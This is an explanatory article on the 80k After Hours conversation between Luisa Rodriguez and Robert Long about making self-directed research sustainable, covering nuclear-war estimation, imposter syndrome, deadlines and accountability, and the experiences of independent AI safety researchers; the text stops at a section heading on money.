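# Luisa Rodriguez and Robert Long on making independent research sustainable and fun

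## The conversation and the research behind it

*Luisa and Robert Long on how to make independent research more fun* is an episode of 80k After Hours, the second podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good. 80,000 Hours lists it under March 2023. The speakers, Luisa Rodriguez and Robert Long, are friends who had both spent long stretches on big, ill-defined questions and found it very hard. They talk mostly about what the work felt like and what got them to publish anyway, and say fairly little about their findings. Long posted the full transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good.

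Rodriguez started out in programme evaluation, estimating the cost-effectiveness of charities and government programmes for several organisations, including a summer at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to her forum profile. She then studied nuclear war at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, and civilisational collapse at the Forethought Foundation. Long is a philosopher who earned his doctorate at New York University while working as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Center for AI Safety describes his subject as possible sentience in AI systems, and he now works on AI welfare at the organisation Eleos. Rodriguez is now one of three hosts of the main 80,000 Hours Podcast, and she interviewed Long for it again in March 2026.

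Rodriguez and Long both call what they did independent research, meaning that the researcher mostly sets the direction, pace and standard of completion, with little or no management. The word can mislead in Rodriguez's case, because she had an employer, a salary and a manager when she wrote about nuclear war. She tells Long that she only ever published on the forum because someone paid her to and they had fixed a day for it, and at times she had daily check-ins. "Independent" here means self-directed, and it covers some people with jobs as well as people who live on individual grants. This matters for her advice, because she already had some of the structure that a researcher without an employer has to find elsewhere.

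### Putting numbers on a nuclear war

In 2019 Rodriguez published a series of posts, listed on Rethink Priorities' *Luisa Rodriguez* page, on how likely a nuclear war is and how many people it would kill. Some of the questions look almost unanswerable. In one post she combines historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to put the chance of a nuclear war between the US and Russia at about 0.38% a year. To estimate the death toll, she built a model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet-like tool that takes ranges as inputs and calculates the resulting range of answers. When Long asks whether it felt wrong to put numbers on this sort of thing at all, she says, "It felt horrible."

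Rodriguez started with facts she could look up, such as the number of nuclear weapons and the populations of the US and Russia. From these she estimated how many people could die if each weapon hit a different city. She tells Long she knew so little about the subject that even this crude calculation taught her something, and she thought it might teach other people something too. She then refined it by assuming that attackers would hit the largest cities first, which raised the estimate, and by adding figures from published papers on how much smoke a burning city sends into the atmosphere.

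Other inputs couldn't be looked up, such as what political leaders would choose to do once a war had begun. She used probability distributions for these, which spread probability across the values an unknown quantity might take. She started with a uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability, and asked herself whether she believed it. Usually she didn't quite believe it, so she added weight where she had a reason to and left the rest alone.

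To illustrate with numbers that aren't from her model, suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 100, and you divide that range into ten equal bins. If you know nothing else, each bin gets 10% and the mean is 50. If you then have one reason to think low values are more likely, you might give the lowest three bins double weight. The weights now add up to thirteen, so each of those three bins gets 2/13, or about 15%, and each of the other seven gets 1/13, or just under 8%. Using the midpoint of each bin, the mean falls to about 42. A rough judgement that low values are somewhat more likely is therefore enough to make the estimate informative.

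Rodriguez estimated how many weapons a war would use, from a minimum of one to a maximum of however many exist. One kind of military strategy would call for very few and another for very many, and she could think of fewer scenarios that ended up in the middle, so she drew a curve that was high at both ends. Long tells her that this is called "bimodal". She says she hadn't known there was a word for it when she drew the curve, which made her feel even worse.

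The shape of the distribution matters because an average can hide it. Doubling the weight of the lowest two and highest two of the ten bins leaves the mean at exactly 50, the same as for someone who knows nothing, but reduces the combined share of the six middle bins from 60% to 43%. Anyone who reported only "about 50" would leave out the one thing they had worked out, that the extremes are more likely than the middle.

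A uniform starting point depends on how the possibilities are divided, which doesn't come up in the conversation. For a Russian attack on American cities, Rodriguez's model had three sizes of strike: 1 to 20 detonations, 21 to 50, and 51 to 1,240. She thought the smallest somewhat more likely than the others, and gave the largest a fair amount of weight and the middle one little. If she had instead spread her probability evenly over every whole number from 1 to 1,240, a strike of 20 weapons or fewer would have got less than 2%. If she had spread it evenly over the three sizes, the same strike would have got a third. Either spread could pass for "I have no idea", but they describe very different wars. So the second step of her method, asking whether she believed the even spread, matters more than the first.

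### What happened when readers opened the model

Rodriguez's great fear was that someone would read one of her probabilities and call her an idiot. It helped that she had written down why she chose each number and linked to a model that anyone could edit. Readers who thought her reasoning was bad could enter a different figure and see the result. Long sums up the attitude as "Make your own damn model!", and Rodriguez agrees.

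Some readers did go through it closely and found errors. In December 2019 Rethink Priorities published her revisions, in which she thanked Carl Shulman, Kit Harris and several others for their feedback. One error was the averaging problem. The original model used the expected number of weapons in a war instead of drawing from the full range of possibilities, so it left out wars with many hundreds of detonations. There were also three typos in the formulas for nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

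| Estimate for a US–Russia nuclear war | June 2019 | December 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct deaths | 35 million | 51 million |
| 90% interval for direct deaths | 23–50 million | 30–75 million |
| Chance of a severe nuclear winter | just under 1% | about 11% |

The corrections moved the central estimate of deaths just outside the old 90% interval and raised the chance of a severe nuclear winter more than tenfold. Rodriguez also added a run of the model for readers more pessimistic than she was about attacks on cities, so they wouldn't have to edit it themselves. That run gave 88 million deaths.

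The open model, then, helped her reach a better answer, but its effect on her nerves is less clear. She had imposter syndrome, a lasting belief that one is less able than others think, despite evidence of competence. In her 2022 article for 80,000 Hours, *My experience with imposter syndrome*, she recalls that the posts got a lot of praise and some criticism of mistakes in her analysis. She took the criticism as confirmation that anyone who read her work closely would find it full of errors. In a personal review, a co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities who had supervised some of the research instead called the December post a great example of how to correct initial errors thoughtfully.

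Rodriguez tells Long that much of the time she couldn't access the good reasons for being open and was simply terrified. But she only needed to believe in them once, on the day of publication.

### Why consciousness is harder

Long likes the idea of starting from a uniform distribution and looking for bumps, but he worries about critics who object to the model's structure. A critic who says that one of your probabilities is too high is easy enough to live with. It is harder to answer one who says that the model has the wrong parts, or that it treats two things as independent when they aren't. An editable spreadsheet doesn't help much there, because changing the numbers can't fix the structure.

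This is model uncertainty, and Long thinks there is far more of it in consciousness than in nuclear war. Rodriguez could count warheads and look up city populations, and even her shakiest political guesses fed into a model that most readers would accept, in which weapons land on places and people there die. Researchers asking whether an AI system is conscious have no such model, because they disagree about what consciousness is and therefore about which facts about a system would count as evidence. Rodriguez says she chose projects with empirical data partly for this reason, and that guessing the probability that an argument about consciousness is right "just sounds impossible to me". But she adds that she would learn something new if Long could narrow the range even slightly.

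Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a table of probabilities that cows, chickens and other species are conscious. He wrote alongside it that he had little reason to think his judgements were well calibrated, and that he could not fully see why his brain had produced those numbers and not others. He also listed four assumptions about the nature of consciousness that he had found persuasive before he began, and warned readers not to treat them as results of the investigation. I think this is about as much as anyone can do while such basic assumptions are in doubt. A reader who rejects them can't fix the table by adjusting its numbers, but can at least see where they disagree with Muehlhauser.

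Muehlhauser gives these examples in a 2017 guide to reasoning transparency, which means stating how you reached a conclusion and how sure you are of it, so that readers can check or change it. He mainly recommends opening with a summary that links to the detail, pointing out which considerations matter most, and saying how confident you are in each major claim and what supports it. The support can be weak as long as you say so. As an example, he quotes his own cost estimates for some sleep research, which he had said came from vague memories of conversations and could be off by an order of magnitude.

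### Two ways to share work too late

Rodriguez and Long both wait too long to share their work, for seemingly opposite reasons. Rodriguez starts on a question assuming that she is dumb and knows nothing, but could perhaps learn a little. By her account, Long starts out thinking that he's pretty smart and that it would be really cool to solve the problem of consciousness in AI systems, but he has an extremely high bar for what counts as finished. Long seems to accept this description. In his introduction to the transcript, he says that never feeling that projects are done is a bottleneck he has particularly struggled with.

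Rodriguez's imposter syndrome harmed both her work and her health. While researching civilisational collapse for a book by the philosopher Will MacAskill, she put off showing him drafts for months, so she missed his comments when they would have been most useful. At Rethink Priorities, she had worked such long hours to make up for her supposed incompetence that she came close to burnout and gave herself a repetitive strain injury. It's hard to say how many researchers are in the same position, because estimates of how common imposter syndrome is vary so widely. Her article for 80,000 Hours cites a review of 62 studies whose estimates run from 9% to 82%, depending on the measure and cutoff used.

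Rodriguez's self-doubt was partly justified. As an exercise she had worked out with a therapist, she asked her manager for negative feedback and got some substantial criticism of her research ability. She concluded that she was a good but not phenomenal researcher, and pretty great at project management and data analysis. She was far from a fraud, but hiding her drafts had kept her from learning about both her weaknesses and her strengths.

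Long doesn't want to give up all of his ambition. He thinks there is value in not assuming at the outset that a problem is beyond you, since everyone else may have assumed the same and never properly tried. He and Rodriguez admire GiveWell's founders, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, for this. They set out as outsiders to work out which charities do the most good, which was a slightly preposterous thing to attempt. But they published provisional conclusions, said what would change their minds, and have updated the results many times since. Long would like to share their belief that success is possible, without requiring himself to solve everything before he publishes anything.

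Long suggests that reasoning transparency helps the writer as well as the reader. He sits down to look into a question, find some evidence and say how he would think about it, but part of his brain soon turns this into "You must solve it." Having to write "I'm about 60% sure, mostly because of these two arguments" reminds him of the more limited task he set out to do. Writing this way also helps Rodriguez, because she can publish without being an authority as long as she is honest about how confident she is. If she turns out to be wrong, readers can see where.

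In her article on imposter syndrome, Rodriguez admits that she caveated everything she wrote at Rethink Priorities so heavily that no reader could tell what she really thought. This appealed to her because it meant readers couldn't catch her not knowing what she was talking about. Being candid about uncertainty means letting readers know what you believe and how strongly, which blanket caveats fail to do, even if they look candid at first. One of her therapy exercises was to remove the unnecessary caveats from her next piece.

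For a perfectionist like Long, the danger is probably that transparency becomes one more standard to meet. Muehlhauser's model case, a GiveWell review of a single malaria charity, has 125 endnotes, and he says this much effort isn't worth it for most analysts.

Long also concedes that knowing all this wasn't enough. He could have said, and even written down, that solving consciousness was not the goal, and he would still have kept drifting back towards it. Rodriguez, the friend who held him to his deadlines, remembers having the same conversation with him many times.

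## Rodriguez and Long's advice: deadlines, company and work one cares about

Long once told a friend about the pitfalls he felt he was in, and she asked him what researchers need in general. He could say right away that they need deadlines, people to check in on them, regular feedback, and sometimes a break, but he had been holding himself to the standard of the few who can do without these things.

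Rodriguez guesses that under 10% of the people she knows would decide to write something for the Effective Altruism Forum and then finish it, or even show someone a draft, as soon as they themselves would think best. Her estimate comes from one circle of friends, perhaps an unusually anxious one, but the argument would hold even if the true figure were 40%. In an ordinary job, a manager sets deadlines and checks on progress, and nobody thinks employees are weak for having a manager. People without one still need deadlines and check-ins, so they should arrange their own and try not to hate themselves for it.

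### Showing people the work

Long thinks the main thing to avoid is working for long stretches without sharing anything. The simplest remedy is a friend or manager who makes you send the draft today, even with unfinished sentences. Rodriguez, who has often held drafts back, says that doing so can mean spending a year on something that would have looked totally different, and much better, if she had asked anyone about its direction.

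Long had also been writing a paper with coauthors entirely in Zoom meetings, which he found extremely fun. It's hard to procrastinate or get stuck in your own head while your colleagues are looking at the same document. Rodriguez imagines that typing in front of them would be nerve-racking at first, but you'd quickly find out which of your ideas were good. Long doesn't claim that this is sustainable or the best way to write everything, and it only works if the coauthors are all free at the same time.

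Rodriguez regularly talked to someone, sometimes every day, about what she had done and where she was stuck. She wanted a "rubber duckie", after the programmers' trick of explaining a bug aloud to a rubber duck and noticing the mistake halfway through. The listener needs patience more than expertise, and she sometimes used unwilling housemates. Talking can prevent days of being stuck on a problem that ten minutes of conversation would have cleared up, which is a smaller failure than leaving a draft unsent.

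Rodriguez and Long disagree about whether researchers need time alone. Long thinks everyone sometimes has to sit alone and think hard, though he adds that most important problems involve plenty of that anyway. Rodriguez says she never needed it. This may be partly because she was mostly estimating quantities, and could stop at any point and tell a housemate which number she was stuck on. A philosopher trying to work out whether an argument about consciousness is sound may have to keep the whole argument in mind for hours before he has anything to say. But Long doesn't make this distinction himself, and he wrote a paper over Zoom.

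### A friend with a date

Rodriguez and Long have each been the other's accountability partner, a person who holds a researcher to stated deadlines without being their employer. In 2019 Rodriguez was working on civilisational collapse and doubted herself so badly that she couldn't type anything. She and Long had daily calls for months. She also agreed in advance to pay him if she missed her goals, and she thinks she paid him hundreds of dollars, so she must have missed quite a few. She still calls the arrangement a favour that she was glad to repay. Because she used the calls and the payments together, it's impossible to say how much either helped.

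In return, Rodriguez's job was to ask Long what he was finishing that month. He was already good at getting work done on any given day, but he struggled over a month or a quarter, when he could have five projects blurring together at once. Rodriguez thought it sensible to share the result after six to twelve months of work, either with the public or with whoever commissioned it. So they set a date and did what they could before it. Often Long would say he needed to share something in two weeks, then a week later want two more. Rodriguez would say no, they would go over the reasons again, and he would agree and share it.

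Experiments on deadlines support this less than one might expect. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, but that these work less well than some deadlines set by others. In one of their studies, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts of computer-generated postmodern prose. They earned ten cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some could choose their own, and the rest had only the final date. Those with evenly spaced deadlines did best. If that were right, it would be a good reason to let a friend pick the date.

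However, *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2024) describes a repeat of the study with 120 people and double the pay, in which the deadlines made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or money earned. The version published in *Psychological Science* (2026) gives the same result. The preprint also describes some odd patterns in the original data. All 60 of the original participants finished everything, while only 54 of the 120 new ones did. New participants who found many errors in one text nearly always found many in the next, but this link was weak or absent in the original data. Participants also estimated how many minutes they had spent on each text. People tend to give such estimates in round numbers, and 145 of the 162 new ones ended in 0 or 5. Only 38 of the 180 original estimates did, which is about what you'd expect if the last digit were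 random. The preprint describes the original data as lacking robustness but doesn't explain how the patterns arose.

Of the 51 people in the replication who never submitted the first text, 32 had logged in to look at it, and 15 had already found errors. They could have submitted all three texts, even blank ones, with about thirty clicks and earned another $5. Evenly spaced deadlines didn't lead people to submit more texts, and if anything, those who had them submitted slightly fewer.

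Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, had reached a similar result with 278 participants at New York University, who put lists of random letter strings into alphabetical order for $15 or $20 a list. A missed deadline meant no payment. Many of the students who could set an early deadline did so, but they completed no more lists than the students who declined. They were also overconfident about how much they would finish. Bisin and Hyndman cite an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham that is closer to real work, which required students to study for 75 hours over five weeks. Intermediate targets, such as 15 hours in the first week, did not lead more of them to reach the total.

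All these tasks, such as proofreading and alphabetising a list, have an obvious end. Long struggled because his projects didn't, and Rodriguez's deadline settled what would count as finished. The experiments didn't test whether that helps, or whether it helps to have a friend who refuses to extend the deadline. But they do make it hard to believe that a deadline is enough by itself.

### Someone who asks, and something to lose

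The psychologist Robert Boice tested something much closer to what Rodriguez and Long did. Sword (2016), in *'Write every day!'*, describes his year-long study of early-career academics who had been writing little. Some carried on as before. Others wrote in short daily sessions and logged their time, and Boice also visited some of these unannounced twice a week to check their records and prod them. The academics he visited wrote more than twice as many pages as those who only kept a log, and more than nine times as many as those who carried on as before. However, Sword points out that Boice had hand-picked ten chronic procrastinators at his own university, and that he ran the experiment and did the prodding himself.

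When Sword tried to copy the method, the daily writing and the log worked well for her, but having a partner didn't. She and a colleague agreed to meet each week and exchange logs. He soon stopped writing, the meetings became mostly apologies, and they gave up. The same thing happened with several later partners. Each had to keep up their own writing routine as well as check on hers, so a partner who fell behind also became less useful as a checker. Rodriguez and Long checked on each other at different times, years apart, and whoever was checking didn't have to account for their own work. That may be one reason their arrangements lasted, though they are friends, so it's hard to rule out that they just like talking to each other.

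Much larger experiments also suggest that reporting to someone helps. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, pooled 138 experiments, with almost 20,000 participants, in which researchers prompted randomly chosen participants to track their progress towards a goal. Tracking improved results by 0.40 standard deviations, which put the average tracker ahead of about 66% of the comparison group. Correcting for missing studies with weak results reduced this to 0.19, or about 58%, though Harkin and colleagues think the correction probably goes too far. The effect was 0.19 when people tracked their progress in private, 0.47 when they reported it and 0.55 when they tracked it in public.

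Another of their findings fits Long's case well. People who tracked their behaviour, such as what they ate, changed that behaviour but had no reliable change in outcomes such as weight. People who tracked outcomes improved them. Long had spent years getting his daily focus right but wasn't finishing projects, and Rodriguez asked him about finished projects. But the goals in these experiments were things like losing weight or lowering blood pressure, which are much easier to measure than progress on a report about consciousness.

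The closest thing to a test of Rodriguez's money stakes is Boice's 1983 study of academics who had trouble finishing their writing. One group avoided all non-essential writing for ten weeks. The rest began by writing only when they felt like it. Some of them then wrote in scheduled sessions whatever their mood, while others had to produce three pages per session or send $15 to an organisation they despised. Everyone counted their pages and noted new ideas that were useful for their work. Krashen (2002) reanalysed the results in *Optimal Levels of Writing Management* and calculated the number of ideas per page.

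| Condition | Pages per day | New ideas per day | New ideas per page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing when they felt like it | 0.3–0.4 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.8 |
| Scheduled writing, no penalty | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Scheduled writing, quota and $15 penalty | 3.2 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

Krashen prefers scheduled writing without the penalty, because the academics under threat had fewer ideas per page and seemed to write just enough to keep their money. But they had more than twice as many ideas per day, and a researcher with a blank page might accept some padding for that. The extra pages were much less fruitful, though. The penalty condition produced 2.3 more pages a day than scheduled writing alone and 0.76 more ideas, or about one idea for every three additional pages.

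These numbers are weak evidence. Each group had only nine people, and according to Sword, 15 of the original 42 volunteers dropped out. The academics who faced the penalty were also the only ones with a page quota, so the quota might explain much of the effect. Boice himself came to recommend such penalties only as a temporary last resort, because people can come to dislike the writing as well as the penalty. Rodriguez's version was gentler, since her money went to a friend. It was also for someone who couldn't write at all, which is about the best case for using a stake.

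### Blocking everything but the document

Long's one purely practical recommendation is Cold Turkey, an app that blocks websites. He blocks everything except Google Docs and puts his phone away, which he says forces you to get some words into the document.

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, tested half of this. They asked 467 iPhone users to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, while leaving calls, texts and other devices alone. A randomly chosen half began straight away and the rest waited two weeks. They measured attention with a five-minute task in which people press a key when they see a city and hold back when they see a mountain. Over the first two weeks, 59% of the people assigned to the block improved, against 46% of those still waiting. The average gain was small by psychology's usual standards,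 but Castelo and colleagues say it is about as large as the decline from ten years of ageing. Mood and mental health improved more.

Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, although most had said they were motivated to use their phones less. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone got more work done, and it didn't restrict laptops, which most researchers use both to write and to procrastinate.

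Patterson (2018), in *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?*, did measure work, among 657 students on an online course. Students who could commit in advance to a limit on distracting websites spent 24% more time on the course than the control group and were 40% more likely to complete it. But a tool that let students block distracting sites when they opened the course page had no detectable effect. Patterson told PBS that the commitment tool also sent emails asking whether students wanted to reset their limit, which acted as a kind of reminder, so the limit may not explain the whole effect. Still, the timing of the decision probably matters, because a block that you have to choose each time you sit down requires self-control when you have least of it. Long's block is worth copying mainly if it becomes a routine, as it has for him.

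But he says the blocker didn't fix his bigger problem. He could do hours of focused work every day and still not finish things in the right order or at the right time.

### Chatbots as company

Long hoped that chatbots could take over some of the listening. He kept ChatGPT open while he worked and sometimes typed in his plan for the day. It usually replied with innocuous advice about taking breaks and drinking enough water. He suspected that he could already have got much more real feedback from it, and he was sure that later models would offer plenty. Rodriguez had asked GPT-3, an older model, for questions to ask him in the interview, and they were decent.

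That was in ChatGPT's early days, and models have become much more capable since. Long thought that just the impression of being in a conversation might help a lot when talking through a problem, which is plausible because the technique originally used a rubber duck as the listener. Unlike a housemate, a chatbot is also available at midnight and doesn't get tired of the subject.

He doubted that it could replace a person who sometimes says "good job" and means it. Accountability is probably even harder to replace. In the experiments that Harkin and colleagues pooled, reporting progress worked better than tracking it privately, and programmes without face-to-face meetings did at least as well as the rest, so people may not need to report in person. But reporting may help because people care what someone else thinks of them, and it isn't clear that telling a chatbot you missed your deadline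 feels like telling a person. You can also close the window, or ask for the extra two weeks in a new conversation. Rodriguez was useful to Long largely because she remembered what he had said and held him to it.

### When the trouble is the work itself

All these tactics assume that you want to do the research and something is getting in the way. Long warns that sometimes you keep feeling bad while working because you fundamentally don't care about the work, and then you shouldn't be doing it. He has made the mistake of trying a different note-taking app, or a different length of Pomodoro (a timed burst of work, traditionally 25 minutes), when he couldn't focus because the subject didn't matter to him. He says this wasn't the problem with his work on AI consciousness.

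Rodriguez made a more deliberate version of the same mistake. As she got involved in effective altruism, she came to believe that she could change a lot about herself. She thought that if a topic was important enough, she could learn to be interested in it, or talk herself into it in some structured way. 80,000 Hours advised treating personal fit as one consideration among others, but she decided it would be even better to ignore fit, do whatever had the most impact and put up with not enjoying the work. "It turns out, I think I just literally cannot," she tells Long. Her work had always been interesting, but it didn't always use what she naturally enjoyed, and she thinks this is partly why she changed jobs so often. It may also have reduced her impact, though she isn't sure.

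The advice about structure has limits, because Rodriguez now thinks there are important topics she couldn't make herself work on even with a great manager and supportive friends. In 2019 she couldn't write because she was afraid the work was no good, so daily calls were a reasonable response. Someone bored by their question would also write nothing, but months of calls and fines might only keep them at it for longer. Neither speaker offers a reliable way to tell the two problems apart. One sensible approach would be to try the easy fixes first, such as sleep, a distraction blocker and a deadline agreed with a friend, and to take it seriously if the work still feels bad after that.

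Long's test for taking on a piece of work is whether it feels like a "negotiated decision" between the motives for and against it. You can still choose something partly boring, as long as you have taken your reluctance seriously and come to accept the work. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and correct distorted thinking, had helped him, but he had also imagined a rational part of himself that needed to control the rest. He thinks a good technique becomes a way of bullying yourself when it is used like that.

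Long would be very surprised if people should never do anything that looks like self-coercion, as "certain corners of Twitter" believe, and he locks himself out of the internet to write. A blocker forces you to do something you already want to do in the longer term. Rodriguez had been trying to overrule what she wanted to do at all, and she says she still feels a strong urge to banish the motives that don't line up with impact. She does know she has those motives. Long thinks it is worse for people who find a motive too painful to admit to, and he compares them to someone steering a ship with a broken rudder, because they can't negotiate with something they won't acknowledge.

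## Independent AI safety researchers on freedom and its costs

Rodriguez had a salary and a manager for some of her hardest work. Many people who research AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have had neither, and several have written about the experience. They struggled with isolation and unfinished projects, much as Rodriguez and Long did. Some also ran out of money or found out late that they didn't know enough mathematics.

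In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth argues for doing independent research despite its costs. He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and set his own research agenda. He argues that alignment suits independent researchers because nobody understands it well enough yet to know how to frame its problems. He thinks the existing approaches are inadequate, and if he's right, the field needs people who aren't committed to any of them.

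Wentworth illustrates the downside of this freedom with an example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Before Newton, each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. They could choose their experiments fairly freely, but they spent much of each book arguing with rival schools. Wentworth expects alignment researchers to do a lot of explaining too, both to get paid and to get useful comments. He thinks choosing their own direction is still a big advantage for the right person.

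Wentworth's argument shows that the field needs some people with new ideas, but not that any particular person will have them if left alone. He quotes another researcher, Adam Shimi, who says that most people who try to go somewhere new end up in the most obvious place. Wentworth's remedy is to use knowledge that others in the field lack, and he drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. So his case is much stronger for someone with an unusual technical background than for a programmer who has read the same blogs as everyone else.

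### Hamming's questions

Wentworth recommends judging a research direction by asking two questions: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth adapted these from Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who joined a table of chemists at lunch and asked what the important problems in their field were. About a week later, Hamming asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important.

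Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is not knowing what the main obstacles are or how their work would remove one. Answering the questions makes you connect your work to an obstacle before you spend a year on a project. He wants people to answer them without a strategy already in mind, because a good argument you think of after choosing a strategy doesn't make the strategy any better.

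The questions would have been a bad starting point for Rodriguez, because she worked up to the hard parts from facts she could look up. They might have been worse for Long. He had no trouble picking an important problem, and "How are you going to solve it?" is very close to the demand he was trying to stop thinking about. The questions can help someone choose a project, but not decide when it's good enough to publish.

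Steve Byrnes replied to Wentworth that he had started out aiming for minor contributions. In 2019 he took up alignment as a hobby, alongside a full-time job and children, hoping to eventually write helpful comments on other people's blog posts. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about different ones for about a year, then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), at the time a major source of grants for this kind of work, which rejected him. Someone passed his application on, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. At the end of 2025, *My AGI safety research* described his continuing work on how to align AI that resembles a brain. He reached this larger problem without having to answer Hamming's second question when he started.

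Other readers were more worried. One thought some people long for an independent researcher's lifestyle and would take financial risks they couldn't afford. Another argued that good research takes longer without a supervisor, and that alignment should try to become an ordinary academic field. A 50-year-old independent researcher warned that even good ideas may get little response on the forum where most of this discussion happens, and told newcomers not to tie their self-worth to it.

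### When nobody else decides that it's finished

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, points out that people who can construct a good research agenda can often get a job, while people who can't will probably do poor research by themselves. He thinks independence still makes sense in several cases, such as when no organisation is pursuing your agenda or there aren't enough jobs. Byrnes chose it because he didn't want to move to another city.

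Hobbhahn had done independent research for about a year alongside his doctorate, and enjoyed it. But he guesses that a typical grant goes worse. The researcher makes some progress, hits a problem, and narrows the project twice. As the money runs out, they write up something unfinished. Readers are nice about it, but the researcher feels dissatisfied and moves on. Hobbhahn didn't base this on a count of real grants, though parts of it resemble the accounts below.

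In *My first year in AI alignment*, Alex Altair describes taking up the question of what optimisation is as a four-week course project in 2022. By December he was still writing up his answer and thought the write-up could easily take several more months.

Another researcher finished a contract at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established alignment organisation, in September 2023. They wanted to work out which kinds of alignment research were useful, and set a hard deadline at the end of the month to stop and reassess. When the day came, they decided they needed a little more time and didn't set a new date. Over the next two months they came to dread sitting down at their desk, and they avoided people because they were embarrassed by how little they had done. They had the same problem as Long, but nobody like Rodriguez to hold them to the deadline when they wanted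 to extend it. Things improved in January, when they joined a course in London and started explaining their half-formed ideas to the other participants. Someone from a nearby organisation spent a weekend helping them build a first version of an experiment, and after that they had a project.

Two people who have done independent AI safety research disagree about how long to stick with a project. One, a software developer, spent 453 hours over ten to twelve months on a project that began at a research camp in 2023. It led to a workshop paper, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, and now advises newcomers to find a structured programme and start with projects of one to two months that senior researchers have approved. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite. Its author used to drop projects whenever they got difficult,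 and got an AI security paper into a workshop by sticking with one for eight months.

Both warn against their own mistake, so the advice is useful only if you know which mistake you tend to make. Long seems to make both, since he had five projects going at once and wouldn't call any of them done. The two cases are also more similar than they look, because 453 hours is only about eleven weeks of work at 40 hours a week. The developer's project took a long time mainly because the work was spread over so much time.

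### Telling whether it's any good

Altair had even more trouble judging his work than finishing it. When he explained his ideas, people mostly said "huh, neat", without calling the ideas wrong or saying they could use them. He hadn't proved a theorem all year, and he couldn't tell whether spending six months on mathematics textbooks would be a waste of time. He tried to apply his ideas to other alignment problems without much success, and counted this as evidence against the ideas.

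Then Altair published his account of the year, and readers replied that they had liked the parts already online and were waiting for the rest. One reader had started trying to resolve the same confusion alone, and told him that sharing what he had could save other people time. After a year of wondering, Altair said the comments gave him a better idea of how the work might be valuable.

It also matters who replies. *Research without permission* is by a newcomer whom several AI companies and fellowships had turned down. She posted her essays on a personal newsletter, where her usual readers encouraged her but never challenged anything, and she couldn't tell whether she was making sense. When she posted in AI communities, strangers picked at her arguments, and she loved it. Rodriguez's housemates could get her unstuck just by listening, but an encouraging friend isn't much help in finding out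 whether an idea is wrong.

One independent researcher recommends avoiding projects where you won't know for a long time whether something is working. They add that knowing whether something works is different from knowing whether it's valuable. An experiment can run perfectly and still answer a question nobody needed to ask. To balance their priorities, they write up imaginary meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project. They sometimes had GPT-4, an older language model, play the parts. They call this perhaps the quirkiest thing they do. They admit that they don't yet have strong evidence that their work is good, and they suspect that people are more productive in groups.

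Looking for fast feedback may also work against Wentworth's reason for being independent. Wentworth expects people who struggle to work without feedback to move towards areas such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Small experiments there can give quick results, and there are plenty of examples to copy. But Wentworth wanted independents to find new ways of framing the problem, which is the work with the slowest feedback.

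In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that jobs and funding also discourage AI safety researchers from tackling ambitious problems. One reply argued that ambition had probably made mechanistic interpretability worse, partly because people weren't careful enough when they claimed progress. Independent researchers can ignore the incentives Braun describes, at least while their grants last, but may have nobody nearby to question an inflated claim.

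### Finding company

Altair has had an attention problem all his life, and the best remedy he has found is to pay someone to sit next to him while he works. He hires graduate students who have their own computer work to do, pays them minimum wage, and spends about a fifth of the time talking through his problems with them. Each extra hour he books gives him roughly another hour of research. His main difficulty is finding enough people to fill a week.

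In 2023 the LTFF paid another researcher to try independent work for two months. They spent a week or two on an open problem in one area of alignment, then moved to another, and kept track of how hopeful they felt. They worked at home for the first month and at a desk in a local effective altruism office for the second, and they say the office made a lot of difference. People there made them take breaks and gave them quick feedback. They also had a month's more experience by then, which may explain some of the difference.

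A collaborator can help more than someone who just works at the next desk. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* tells newcomers not to work alone. Its author estimates that explaining your thinking to an invested collaborator gives you about 80% of the calibration you would get from a mentor, though that number is obviously a guess. Long had high hopes for feedback from chatbots, but this author found that they could reinforce a flawed premise and waste a lot of time.

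*Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a more settled arrangement, in which grants and donations covered its author's research for 2025 and 2026. The author held weekly meetings with four mentees in spring 2025, and the meetings continued after the project ended. Two of the mentees became coauthors on a paper. The author spent November at a writing residency, writing a post every day, which was exhausting but let them write up many ideas they had had in mind for some time. They wrote the update mainly because Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, nudged them.

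Gretta Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, says she began full-time alignment work on January 1st, after managing communications at MIRI, and is now learning Wentworth's research from him. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. She has found that he has many ideas he has never properly written down, and one of her jobs this year is to write them up. In 2021 Wentworth called writing up one's ideas a central part of the job. If even he has fallen behind on it, other people working alone probably have too.

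### Money, and what it has to pay for

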